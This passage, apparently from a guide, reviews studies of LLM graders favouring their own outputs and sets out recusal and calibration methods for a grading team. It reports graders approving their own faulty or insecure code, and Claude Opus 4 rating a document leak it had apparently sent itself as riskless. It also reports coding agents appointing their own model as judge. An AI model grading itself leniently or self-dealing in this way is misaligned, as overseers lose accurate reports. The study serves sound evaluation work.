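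The experiment still leaves simpler explanations open. Training taught the models to pick their own summary from a pair, so they may have kept picking it when asked which summary was better. Training a model to choose the longer summary doesn't test for this. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were also poor graders before the training, since swapping the order of the summaries reversed 58% and 89% of their preferences. A grader that chooses by position scores about half on both tests, so any training that makes it rely more on the text could move both scores together. Panickssery and colleagues write that their evidence does not fully establish the cause, and that they did not control for the quality of the summaries.

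Later studies controlled for quality, and much of the apparent bias went away. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for weak grading, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models' preference for their own answers was often deserved. Undeserved preference persisted mainly when the grader had done the task badly itself. This can be explained without assuming that the model recognizes its own output, because a model that got a question wrong may still believe its answer.

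### Disguising the author

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested recognition more directly by altering the text. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. The models then graded pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. In about 6,700 cases where the grader's own answer was the wrong one, the correlation between claiming that answer as its own and preferring it was 0.63.

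When a separate model replaced two words in each grader's answer with synonyms, the graders recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The edits had a much smaller effect when a grader compared two other models' answers, so a loss of quality can't explain most of the change. Human raters also judged the original and edited versions of 500 examples to be equally good.

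Mahbub and Feng had each grader paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers sounded like the grader. This should have reduced the bias further if style were the only cue, but both recognition and self-preference went up. They attribute this to the graders choosing the answer they agreed with once the differences in style were gone. This also makes the correlation of 0.63 harder to interpret, because a grader that believes option B is correct may say both that the answer with B is better and that it wrote that answer, without either judgement causing the other.

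Style still affected the stronger graders' choices. When Mahbub and Feng had a grader write the reason for the rival's correct option, so that the reason was in the grader's own style, the three larger models chose that option more often.

This suggests having a model that is neither the grader nor a candidate reword every candidate's replies before grading. That is risky for the refund team, because changing "may" to "will" could turn a correct reply into a false promise, and the team would then be grading the rewording model's mistake. Rewording also can't stop a grader from agreeing with a reply that repeats its own misreading of the policy.

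### Predictable text

A grader could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is what it would expect to read. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of pieces (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to each piece after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every piece a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. If it gave every piece a probability of one in two, the perplexity is 2, and the text is more predictable. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing likely pieces.

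Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for this effect in 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with answers from two models and a human vote. They first measured self-preference in eight graders. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote on 94.5% of the pairs in which people preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those in which people preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight graders.

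Errors in the human votes could produce a gap of that size. Suppose GPT-4's answers were really better in 95% of pairs and each vote was right 90% of the time. About two-thirds of the votes against GPT-4 would then be wrong. A perfect, impartial grader would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, a gap of 67 points.

To test the effect of predictability, Wataoka and colleagues calculated how much the two answers in each pair differed in perplexity, and how often a grader chose each one. Four of the six graders they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the grader had written one of the answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text.

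That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test the explanation on the grader with the largest gap. Most of the graders they tested were small models from 2023, and several showed little or no self-preference.

### Comparing equally predictable outputs

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations in an appendix to their study of rubric grading, using the nine of their 12 graders with publicly downloadable weights. For each grader, they divided all the models' outputs into four equal groups by perplexity and calculated the self-preference ratio within each group, where 1 means no self-preference. They also asked each grader whether it had written each output, and calculated separate ratios for the outputs it labeled as its own and those it did not. The brackets give 95% intervals.

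| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter | Own output, recognised | Own output, not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

If predictability explained all of the self-preference, the ratios in the first column would all be close to 1. On code the ratio was 1.48, so the graders still favoured their own failures by about half. The remaining effect was tiny on medical answers and absent on IFEval. The other three quarters can't be used to test this, because they contain few of a grader's own outputs. Predictability also varies within a quarter, so a grader's own code may be more predictable to it than the other code in the first quarter, which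 could explain part of the 1.48.

On code, graders were nearly twice as likely to pass their own failing programs as other models' when they labeled the programs as their own, but less likely when they labeled them as not their own. This is better evidence than the fine-tuning experiment that recognition triggers self-preference, because nobody had trained these graders to identify their own work. It is still only a correlation, since a grader may label a program as its own because it judges the program correct.

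The nine graders may also have differed in how readily they claimed authorship. When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time, GPT-4 denied writing almost any of them, including its own, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to claim them. If the nine graders differed in this way, the gap between the recognised and unrecognised columns would partly reflect differences between graders.

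Length mattered even more than recognition. Across all 12 graders, the ratio on code was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a grader's own programs and 5.32 for the longest. Long programs are harder to check, so a grader may miss more of its own mistakes in them. A team with limited expert time could therefore have people recheck the longest outputs first.

Wataoka and colleagues also suggest giving a grader's vote less weight in a panel when an output is very predictable to that grader. They did not test this, and it requires access to the grader's probabilities. If predictability is part of the cause, a grader may also favour outputs from a related model with a similar style, so a team should check those too.

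### Telling the grader who wrote it

The effect of a label is easier to test, because researchers can change the label and leave everything else alone. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also removed differences in writing style by giving ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. They had each model choose the 20 most useful sentences for a story, 30 times. The choices were distinctive enough for a simple program to identify the model behind 50.7% of the selections, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

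All ten models then graded all 300 selections without knowing which model had made each one. They scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher on average than the other models' selections, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly. Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower than the other models'.

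Chae and colleagues still found an average self-preference of 0.181 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each grader. The average fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything one of two neighbouring scores. As in the earlier tests, a grader that can barely tell good work from bad can appear to favour its own work even when it doesn't.

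Although average self-preference was near zero, some graders may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. In a version of the analysis that kept all ten graders and let self-preference vary between them, its standard deviation was 0.41 points.

In the label test, the researchers paired one of a grader's own selections with one from another model that the grader had scored almost equally. The grader then scored each selection twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. Selections labeled as the grader's own scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the quality being graded, and 0.43 points higher on average. The true source made no measurable difference.

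Comparing these scores with the unlabelled ones shows which label caused the gap:

| Grader | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The other four graders behaved like Gemini and Kimi, raising scores for replies labelled as their own and lowering them for replies labelled as another model's. Describing every reply as another model's work would therefore treat the candidates alike but not make grading neutral, because the grader could be harsher than it was on unlabelled anchor cases. It is safer to name no author and to remove clues to authorship, such as the assistant naming itself in a reply.

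The effect was smaller on more ordinary material. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 1-to-10 scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. When Panickssery and colleagues had earlier swapped the labels on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 followed the false labels on XSUM, but the labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or on Llama 2.

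### Coding agents and their own company's code

Company names had little effect on scores in a test of two coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In the test, reported in the research newsletter Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 graded 25 pieces of Python code of varying quality. The researchers randomly attributed each piece to Claude, OpenAI's Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude scored code labelled "Claude" and "Codex" about equally. Codex scored code with its own label slightly higher than code labelled "Claude", and both agents gave somewhat higher scores to code attributed to a human.

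This doesn't contradict the story-selection result. Code gives a grader more to check than a list of story ideas does, so a label may matter less. A company's name also carries its reputation, and "Claude" is not quite the same as "you". With only 25 pieces of code, the test could also have missed a small effect.

The agents were much less even-handed when they designed the grading themselves. Free Systems gave them 30 scenarios, such as certifying an election or settling a contract dispute, and asked them to appoint models as judges. When they could name any model, Codex and Claude both almost always appointed their own. Codex usually changed its choice when the prompt recommended a competitor, but Claude still appointed itself 92% of the time.

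The software around the model seems to have caused most of Claude's persistence. Without Claude Code, the same Opus 4.6 appointed itself in only 7% of runs after the same recommendation. Claude Code adds its own instructions and descriptions of Anthropic's tools, which may steer the model towards Anthropic's products. If the refund team has a coding agent build its grading program, the team should specify which model will grade and check the finished code, because the agent may otherwise fill in its own model's name.

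### Grading in the same conversation

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the assistant. A team can ask a model to check its reply in the next turn, or paste the reply into a new conversation and ask for a grade there. Continuing the original conversation is simpler, and often cheaper because the computer can reuse earlier work.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements using ten models. In one test, GPT-5 wrote code to fix real software faults and rated each fix for correctness. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured the accuracy of the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one. A perfect grader scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

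| How the grader saw GPT-5's fix | GPT-5 as grader | Claude Sonnet 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, from the user | 0.99 | — |
| In the assistant's previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The errors arose when the grader had written the fix and the fix also appeared in its own earlier turn. GPT-5 could judge its own fixes almost perfectly in a new conversation, so its mistakes in the other two arrangements were not simply due to an inability to see the faults. Placing a fix in the grader's earlier turn was not enough by itself, since Claude Sonnet 4 remained accurate when GPT-5's fixes appeared as if Claude had written them. Ratings rose most for failed fixes, which are the ones a check is supposed to catch.

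The effect was sometimes much larger on safety questions. In one test, comments planted in the software induced models to write insecure code, and a grader was five times as likely to approve that code when it appeared in the grader's own earlier turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had apparently sent the document itself. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the effect.

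The team should grade each reply in a new conversation, with the reply in the user's turn, which takes little effort. If it has to keep the check in the original conversation, it should test the grader on replies the grader has just written. GPT-5's method in the table above would have passed if it had been tested only on a fixed set of other models' replies.

A new conversation doesn't remove every kind of self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was far more lenient towards its own failing code, even though it graded all the code in the same format.

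### Why labels mattered in one study and not the other

Khullar and colleagues also showed graders the same insecure code in a new conversation and told each grader that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A grader's average ratings under these descriptions typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. Khullar and colleagues concluded that stating the author does not by itself cause the bias, whereas Chae and colleagues concluded that a label alone does.

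The two papers' measurements differ less than their conclusions do. Chae and colleagues' average effect of 0.43 points is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and their effect on the overall score for research proposals is about 2% of the distance from 1 to 10. A difference of 0.5 points on Khullar and colleagues' scale is 5%. An effect as small as the one on research proposals could therefore fall within the variation that Khullar and colleagues treated as negligible. They were comparing that variation with the much larger drop caused by the grader's own earlier turn, while Chae and colleagues had 4,800 gradings to help them detect a small average shift.

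The tasks probably explain some of the remaining difference. No fact settles whether 20 story ideas deserve a 4 or a 5, so a grader has little besides the label to base a score on, whereas insecure code contains a fault that the grader can find. The research proposals leave the grader an intermediate amount of freedom, but their label effect was the smallest that Chae and colleagues measured on a total score, so the type of task can't explain all of the difference. Chae and colleagues also tested newer models than the other study did.

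An earlier turn may trigger self-preference differently from a label. A language model continues the text it is given, and after the assistant has offered a fix, the text is more likely to continue with the assistant defending the fix than condemning it. Khullar and colleagues call this prior commitment, but they did not examine the models' internals. Separating the explanations would require one experiment that varies both the label and the turn, with the same graders and material.

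### Finding the trigger in the team's own grader

The refund team can run a version of that experiment on its 150 faulty replies from the grader. The team first has them graded without labels in new conversations, then changes one thing at a time. Because each reply is compared only with itself, differences in quality between replies can't explain a change in the verdict.

Suppose the grader passes 60 of the 150 replies in the unlabelled test. When the prompt adds that the grader wrote them, 15 replies go from fail to pass and 4 go from pass to fail, raising the total to 71. If the label made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so the team has good reason to suspect that the label affects the grades. The team can repeat the test with each reply placed in the grader's previous turn, and again with reworded replies.

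The team should make the same changes to the 150 faulty replies from other candidates. If rewording makes the grader fail more replies from every candidate, the editor has probably damaged the replies, and the result is weak evidence about self-preference.

In the earlier example, the grader passed 40% of its own faulty replies and 25% of the faulty replies from others. If it saw those replies unlabelled and in new conversations, neither labels nor earlier turns can explain the gap. The gap would then have to come from the style of the replies, their content or how hard their faults are to spot, and cleaning up the prompt would not remove it.

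## Deciding when a model should not grade

A grader may pass too many of its own faulty replies even when the team hides the author's name and starts a new conversation for each reply. The team then has to decide whether that model should grade its own replies at all, and what to do about similar models.

### Three strengths of the rule

Suppose the refund team has four candidates: the grader itself, a smaller model from the same company, a model that another company trained on the grader's answers, and a model with no known connection to the grader. A recusal rule can cover one, two or three of them:

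- Under the weakest rule, a model doesn't score its own output. The grader may still mark the other three candidates.
- A stronger rule adds the rest of the model's family, which leaves the grader two candidates.
- The strongest rule adds every model trained on the grader's outputs, which leaves only the unconnected model.

A team can usually apply the own-output and family rules using only the models' names. To apply the strongest rule, it has to know what each candidate was trained on, and most developers don't publish that.

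The team also has to decide how much of the grading to reassign when a model is recused. The model can skip only the replies that the rule covers, or another grader can score the whole comparison. The second option is safer because a candidate's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own, so a model that grades its rivals harshly can raise its own rank without ever scoring itself. Using a single outside grader also puts all the candidates on one scale.

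### Conflict rules in courts and peer review

A US federal judge must step aside from any proceeding in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned", according to the statute on GovInfo. Reasonable doubt about the judge's impartiality is enough, without proof of bias. The judge must leave the whole proceeding, not just the issues that raise the doubt.

Peer review has similar rules, although they vary between journals and funders. Editors usually don't let people review their own papers or those of close colleagues, recent co-authors, and former supervisors or students, and they can normally find another reviewer. These exclusions resemble the three strengths of the rule for graders, with colleagues in place of models from the same family and students in place of models trained on the grader's outputs.

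Courts can't always replace a judge who has a conflict of interest. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) explains that judges may still hear a case if virtually every other available judge has the same disqualifying interest and nobody could otherwise hear it. An article from the law firm Wiggin (2019) traces the rule to England in 1430. In *Evans v. Gore* (1920), a judge challenged the income tax on his salary, and the Supreme Court decided the case although the tax affected the justices' own pay. The Court also decided *United States v. Will* (1980), a case about cancelled pay rises for federal judges, because refusing would have denied the parties "their right to a forum".

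The exception is narrow. An opinion in *United States v. Claiborne* (1986), which the legal research service Alexi quotes, notes that another judge can normally replace a conflicted one, and reserves the rule of necessity for cases where no replacement is possible. The refund team should be equally strict and claim necessity only if it has tried other graders on its anchor cases and found none good enough, not because it already pays for one company's model.

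A team with anchor cases can measure how often a grader errs in its own favour, which a court can't do for a judge, so the team can rely on error rates for internal decisions. A published ranking is closer to a court case, because the grader's developer has sales at stake and readers usually can't inspect the error rates.

### Models trained on the grader's outputs

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers that a stronger model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a grader favours its own students.

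Researchers had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of a small student model, Mistral 7B, each on one teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, to keep out other models' influence. The students answered 1,305 questions from two benchmarks, and each teacher compared the students' answers in pairs.

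For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate that its own teacher gave it with the win rate that the other teacher gave it:

leakage = (own teacher's win rate − other teacher's win rate) / (own teacher's win rate + other teacher's win rate)

Li and colleagues average this over the two students in a pair. If each student has a win rate of 60% when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher judges, the score is 20 / 100, or 20%. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a high score by itself.

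| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were impartial. If the two models have similar tastes, each may favour both students more than a person would, and the formula would not detect it. A high score shows that two graders disagree, but not which one is wrong.

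Li and colleagues therefore also used pairs that people had judged, each with one answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the student's answer when people had preferred the other one, then subtracted how often GPT-4 rejected the student's answer when people had preferred it. The difference was 17.8 percentage points in the students' favour.

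A grader may also be related to a candidate less directly. In the next table, the candidates are student models, all copies of Mistral 7B, and the relation is between the grader and the model that wrote the student's training answers.

| Who wrote the training answers | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The grader | 23.6% |
| A student of the grader, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the grader, using different prompts | 22.3% |
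| A model from the grader's family and series | 8.9% |
| A model from the grader's family but another series | 2.8% |

Graders favoured models trained through an intermediate student almost as much as their direct students, so a rule that covers only direct students would miss some cases. The 2.8% may understate the family effect because the graders in that row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker, and graders that chose at random would have zero leakage.

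Leakage also depended on how the students learned. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers only judged which of two answers was better, and to −2.7% when the students only saw a few of the teachers' answers in their prompts. When Li and colleagues diluted the teachers' answers with other training data, leakage fell roughly in proportion, but they found no share of teacher answers small enough to eliminate it.

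A team can't detect this leakage by asking the grader. The teachers did about as well as guessing when asked to recognise their students' answers. A small program trained to do this identified the right student 82.4% of the time, so some of the teacher's style evidently survives training. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

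Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in a public leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the grader, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than human voters did, and GPT-4 itself one place higher. Four models are too few to support a strong conclusion.

### Relatives that are harder to identify

Training a grader on another model's verdicts can also make the two related. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues) describes how small graders trained on a powerful model's verdicts learn to prefer that model's answers. If the refund team buys a specialised grader trained on GPT-4's verdicts, it should treat GPT-4 as a relative of the grader.

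Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, looked for relations among 12 models that handle both images and text. Each model wrote a caption for 4,500 photographs, then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without. They rescaled each grader's scores to remove differences in severity and spread. For each model's captions, they then measured how many standard deviations each grader's scores were above or below the average of the 12 graders.

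All 12 models scored their own captions above that average, both with and without the human captions. With the human captions included, the figures ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5. These figures measure how unusual a grader's score is, not how many points it adds. The highest possible value with 12 graders is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5 was almost the only grader to rate its captions so highly, but the gap in points could still be small.

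The evidence that models give higher scores to others in their family is more mixed. Four of the models contain a version of Qwen, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave one another's captions were above average. If each score were equally likely to be above or below average, at least nine would be above it about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive at best. LLaVA-1.5 scored two of its successors 1.40 and 1.30 standard deviations above average, which is easier to explain because both reuse parts of its training material. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also gave each other high scores. Koyama and colleagues couldn't determine the cause because the training data is secret.

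The refund team can look for such relations in its own scores, provided several graders have marked the same replies:

extra favour = score − grader's average − candidate's average + overall average

Suppose a grader gives one candidate an average of 7.4. The grader averages 6.0 across all candidates, the candidate averages 7.2 across all graders, and the overall average is 6.8. The extra favour is 7.4 − 6.0 − 7.2 + 6.8, or 1.0 point. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the grader may be detecting a real strength that the others miss. The team should have experts check some of the candidate's replies.

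### The case for recusal

A model is a poor grader on questions it got wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had 11 graders compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, exam questions and code, where a program could check the results. Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on exam questions when that answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

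Much of this may be misunderstanding rather than favouritism, but the grader passes the faulty answers either way. Having the graders reason step by step before giving a verdict lowered the rate, although other studies found that longer reasoning had mixed effects.

Recusal also takes less work than showing that a model grades its own output fairly. Using an outside grader takes one more run over the replies and the anchor cases, while testing the original grader for fairness may take about 300 expert-labelled faulty replies, half of them its own. If the ranking is published, readers can check at least the two weaker forms of recusal from the names of the models.

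### Objections to recusal

Most apparent self-preference disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, so a team shouldn't assume that every model favors its own output. But the exceptions include strong models, which a team is most likely to choose as graders.

**The best grader may be one of the candidates, in which case recusal would exclude it from grading.** *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between how well a model does a task and how accurately it grades.

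The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because one answer in every graded pair was the grader's own. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions, a rival is right on 40%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model is right on 48% of questions, and only the rival is right on 8%. If the model always chose its own answer, it would grade 86% of these questions correctly. A model that was right on only 40% of questions would score 50% against the same rival. Graders that always chose their own answers would therefore show a strong correlation between how well they answer questions and how well they grade.

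Pombal and colleagues' study offers better evidence for the objection. GPT-5 passed a smaller share of unrelated models' failing code than any of the other 11 graders, but it was also the most partial to its own code by the study's ratio. A candidate can therefore be the best available grader of other models' work, though a team would also need to check its true-pass rate, because a low false-pass rate can come from strictness.

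Even then, a slightly worse grader can give a better ranking. Suppose 40% of the refund grader's own replies are good, compared with 50% of a rival's. The refund grader passes 90% of good replies, 40% of its own faulty replies and 25% of the rival's faulty replies. Overall, it passes 60% of its own replies and 57.5% of the rival's, so it wrongly ranks itself first. An unrelated grader also passes 90% of good replies, but it passes 38% of the refund grader's faulty replies and 30% of the rival's. Overall, it passes 58.8% of the refund grader's replies and 60% of the rival's, so it correctly ranks the rival first.

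| | True share of good replies | Pass rate from the refund grader | Pass rate from the unrelated grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund grader's replies | 40% | 60% | 59% |
| Rival's replies | 50% | 57.5% | 60% |

The refund grader ranks itself first. The unrelated grader correctly ranks the rival first, but by only about 1 point instead of 10, because it also has trouble spotting the faults in the refund grader's replies. Recusal removes favouritism but not that difficulty, so the team may still need separate error rates for each candidate.

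**No grader is completely unrelated to the model it grades.** Models learn from overlapping collections of text, some of it written by other models, and the captioning study found favouritism even between models from different companies. Requiring complete independence would therefore rule out every model as a grader. However, some graders are less related than others, and the team can choose the least related one that grades well enough. In Li and colleagues' tests, leakage was 23.6% when the grader had taught the student and 8.9% when another model from the grader's series had.

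These arguments support leaving a model out of any comparison that includes its own output or its family's, if another grader is good enough. The strongest rule is harder to apply mechanically, because the team may not know whether a candidate learned from the grader's outputs. If it knows the candidate did, it should treat the two models as family. Otherwise, it should check the scores for signs that the grader unduly favours the candidate.

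### How dropping self-scores can reward the harshest grader

When several models grade one another, deleting each model's score for itself, the obvious form of recusal, can make a fair result unfair.

Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, and each deserves a 7. None of them favours itself. A scores everything one point too low, B is accurate, and C scores everything one point too high.

| Candidate | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C | Average of all three | Average without the self-score |
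|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

With the full panel, all three models tie at 7. Without the self-scores, A ranks first because it no longer receives its own harsh mark, and C ranks last because it loses its own generous one. Excluding self-scores would therefore let a developer raise its model's rank by making the model a harsher grader.

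With *n* models, the gap that this creates between two equally good candidates is

gap = difference between the two graders' offsets / (n − 1)

An offset is how far a grader scores above or below the true score. Grader A's offset is −1 and grader C's is +1, so the gap is 2 / 2, or 1 point. With ten models and the same two offsets, the gap would be 2 / 9, or about 0.2 points.

In a small group, this error can easily be larger than the error that recusal was meant to remove. If A gave itself 0.6 points too many, its average from the full panel would rise by only 0.2 points, to 7.2, whereas deleting the self-scores raises it to 7.5. The deletion would make A's average more accurate only if A favoured itself by more than 1.5 points.

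Centring each grader on the anchor cases first solves this. Suppose the experts' average on those cases is 6, while A averages 5, B averages 6 and C averages 7. The team adds one point to all of A's scores and subtracts one point from all of C's. Every score in the table is now 7, so the three models tie with or without the self-scores.

The team should exclude a grader's own outputs, and those of related models, from this calculation. Suppose a third of the anchor cases come from A, and A gives its own output 1.5 extra points. A's average offset would then be −0.5 instead of −1, so the team would add only half a point to the scores A gives. A would finish with 7 and the other two with 6.75, so A's bias toward its own output would still affect the result through the calibration.

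### Alternatives to recusal

A team can reduce self-preference without removing the grader, or combine recusal with other measures:

| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind grading in a new conversation | Effects of names and of the grader's own earlier turn | Favour for a familiar style, shared mistakes | Almost nothing |
| A rival model as grader | The first grader's favour for itself | The rival's favour for its own output, hidden relations | One more grader to calibrate |
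| A panel | Part of each member's favour for itself | Mistakes that the members share | One call per member for each reply |
| Correction with error rates for the grader's own output | A wrong average pass rate | Wrong verdicts on individual replies | Expert labels for many of the grader's own replies |
| UDA | Disagreement between graders | A bias that most graders share | Verdicts from many graders, and training |
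| Program checks | All grader bias on the items they cover | Items that need judgement | Writing and maintaining the checks |
| Human audit | Wrong verdicts in the replies that people recheck | Wrong verdicts in the rest | Experts' time |

A rival model works best as a grader if it isn't also a candidate. If two candidates grade each other, each one's rank depends on how harshly the other grades, and the team has to reconcile two grading scales.

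Li and colleagues used human-labelled pairs to compare four ways of reducing GPT-4's bias towards its student models. The bias started at 17.8 points. Changing the prompt left it at 18.3 and paraphrasing the answers at 18.7, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. An adjustment based on a separate set of held-out cases lowered it to 7.3. These results, which Li and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that measuring the bias on labelled cases and adjusting for it works better than asking the grader to avoid it.

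Koyama and colleagues combined five models into a panel, weighting each model's scores to fit human scores. The panel scored InternVL2.5's captions 0.34 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.03 when InternVL2.5 graded itself. They chose this panel because it showed the least self-preference overall, so the result looks somewhat better than it would in a new test. The panel took five times as many calls as a single model, but it agreed with people only about as well as GPT-4o alone on one set of captions (56.4 against 56.1, where 100 is perfect) and slightly less well on another (59.0 against 61.5).

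#### How UDA works

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct graders without human labels. Their method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (*UDA*), changes how a series of pairwise verdicts becomes a ranking.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each grader keeps a rating for every candidate and updates it after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

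The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of a win given the two current ratings, and *K* sets how much one comparison can change those ratings. With the usual *K* of 32 and two equally rated candidates, the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5), or 16 points.

UDA changes *K* and the result for each comparison. The grader first writes its own answer to the question. A small neural network then measures how similar each candidate's answer is to the grader's and to the other candidate's. If the winning answer closely resembles the grader's own, the network might lower *K* to 12 and count the win as 0.7. The winner would then gain only 12 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 2.4 points. UDA trains the network to bring each grader's ratings closer to the average ratings of all the graders.

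Ten models served as both graders and candidates. On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the typical spread between graders' ratings of the same candidate from 194 points to 71 and raised the average correlation between a grader's ratings and human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of all ten graders, without UDA, had a correlation of 0.89, so a team that already has ten graders' verdicts would do better to average them. UDA is more useful if the team trains the network once and then wants to use a single grader on new questions. Each correlation is based on only ten candidates, so the exact values are uncertain.

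Training graders to agree with each other can make them agree less with people. In another of the paper's experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed the comparison with the grader's own answer. The spread fell even further, to 66 points, but the correlation with people dropped to 0.51, lower than before any correction. They also warn that if most graders share a bias, such as favoring long answers, UDA may strengthen it. A team that uses UDA therefore still needs some human labels to check the result.

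#### Where to aim a human audit

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* recommends focusing human review on the kinds of task that the grader itself does badly. This is a good way to find wrong verdicts, but it can't show how common they are, because the experts see only the hard cases. The refund team should also have experts recheck a random sample of the replies that the grader both wrote and passed. If they recheck 60 and find no faulty ones, probably fewer than 5% of all such replies are faulty.

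### A decision procedure

1. Use a program for every item that a program can check, and a grader only for the rest.

2. List the possible graders and write down how each one is related to each candidate: the same model, the same family, trained on the other's outputs or verdicts, or unknown. Treat a known training link as a family relation.

3. Test the graders that have no known relation to any candidate on held-out anchor cases. Compare the top of the interval for the false-pass rate with a maximum chosen in advance, and check that the true-pass rate is acceptable. If a grader passes, let it mark every candidate, blind and in new conversations, and leave the related models out of the comparison.

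4. If no single unrelated grader is good enough, test a panel of them in the same way. A panel that passes should also mark every candidate.

5. If only a candidate or its relative is good enough, apply the rule of necessity. Let that model grade, again blind and in new conversations, but have experts label a random sample of its own and its relatives' replies. Use those labels to estimate these candidates' pass rates, and report the relation with the results.

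6. If the candidates have to grade one another, centre every grader on anchor cases from models unrelated to it before deleting any self-scores.

7. Before relying on a narrow lead, have another unrelated grader mark the leading candidates' replies. If the order changes, report a tie or ask people to judge those replies.

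## What developers and benchmark makers do

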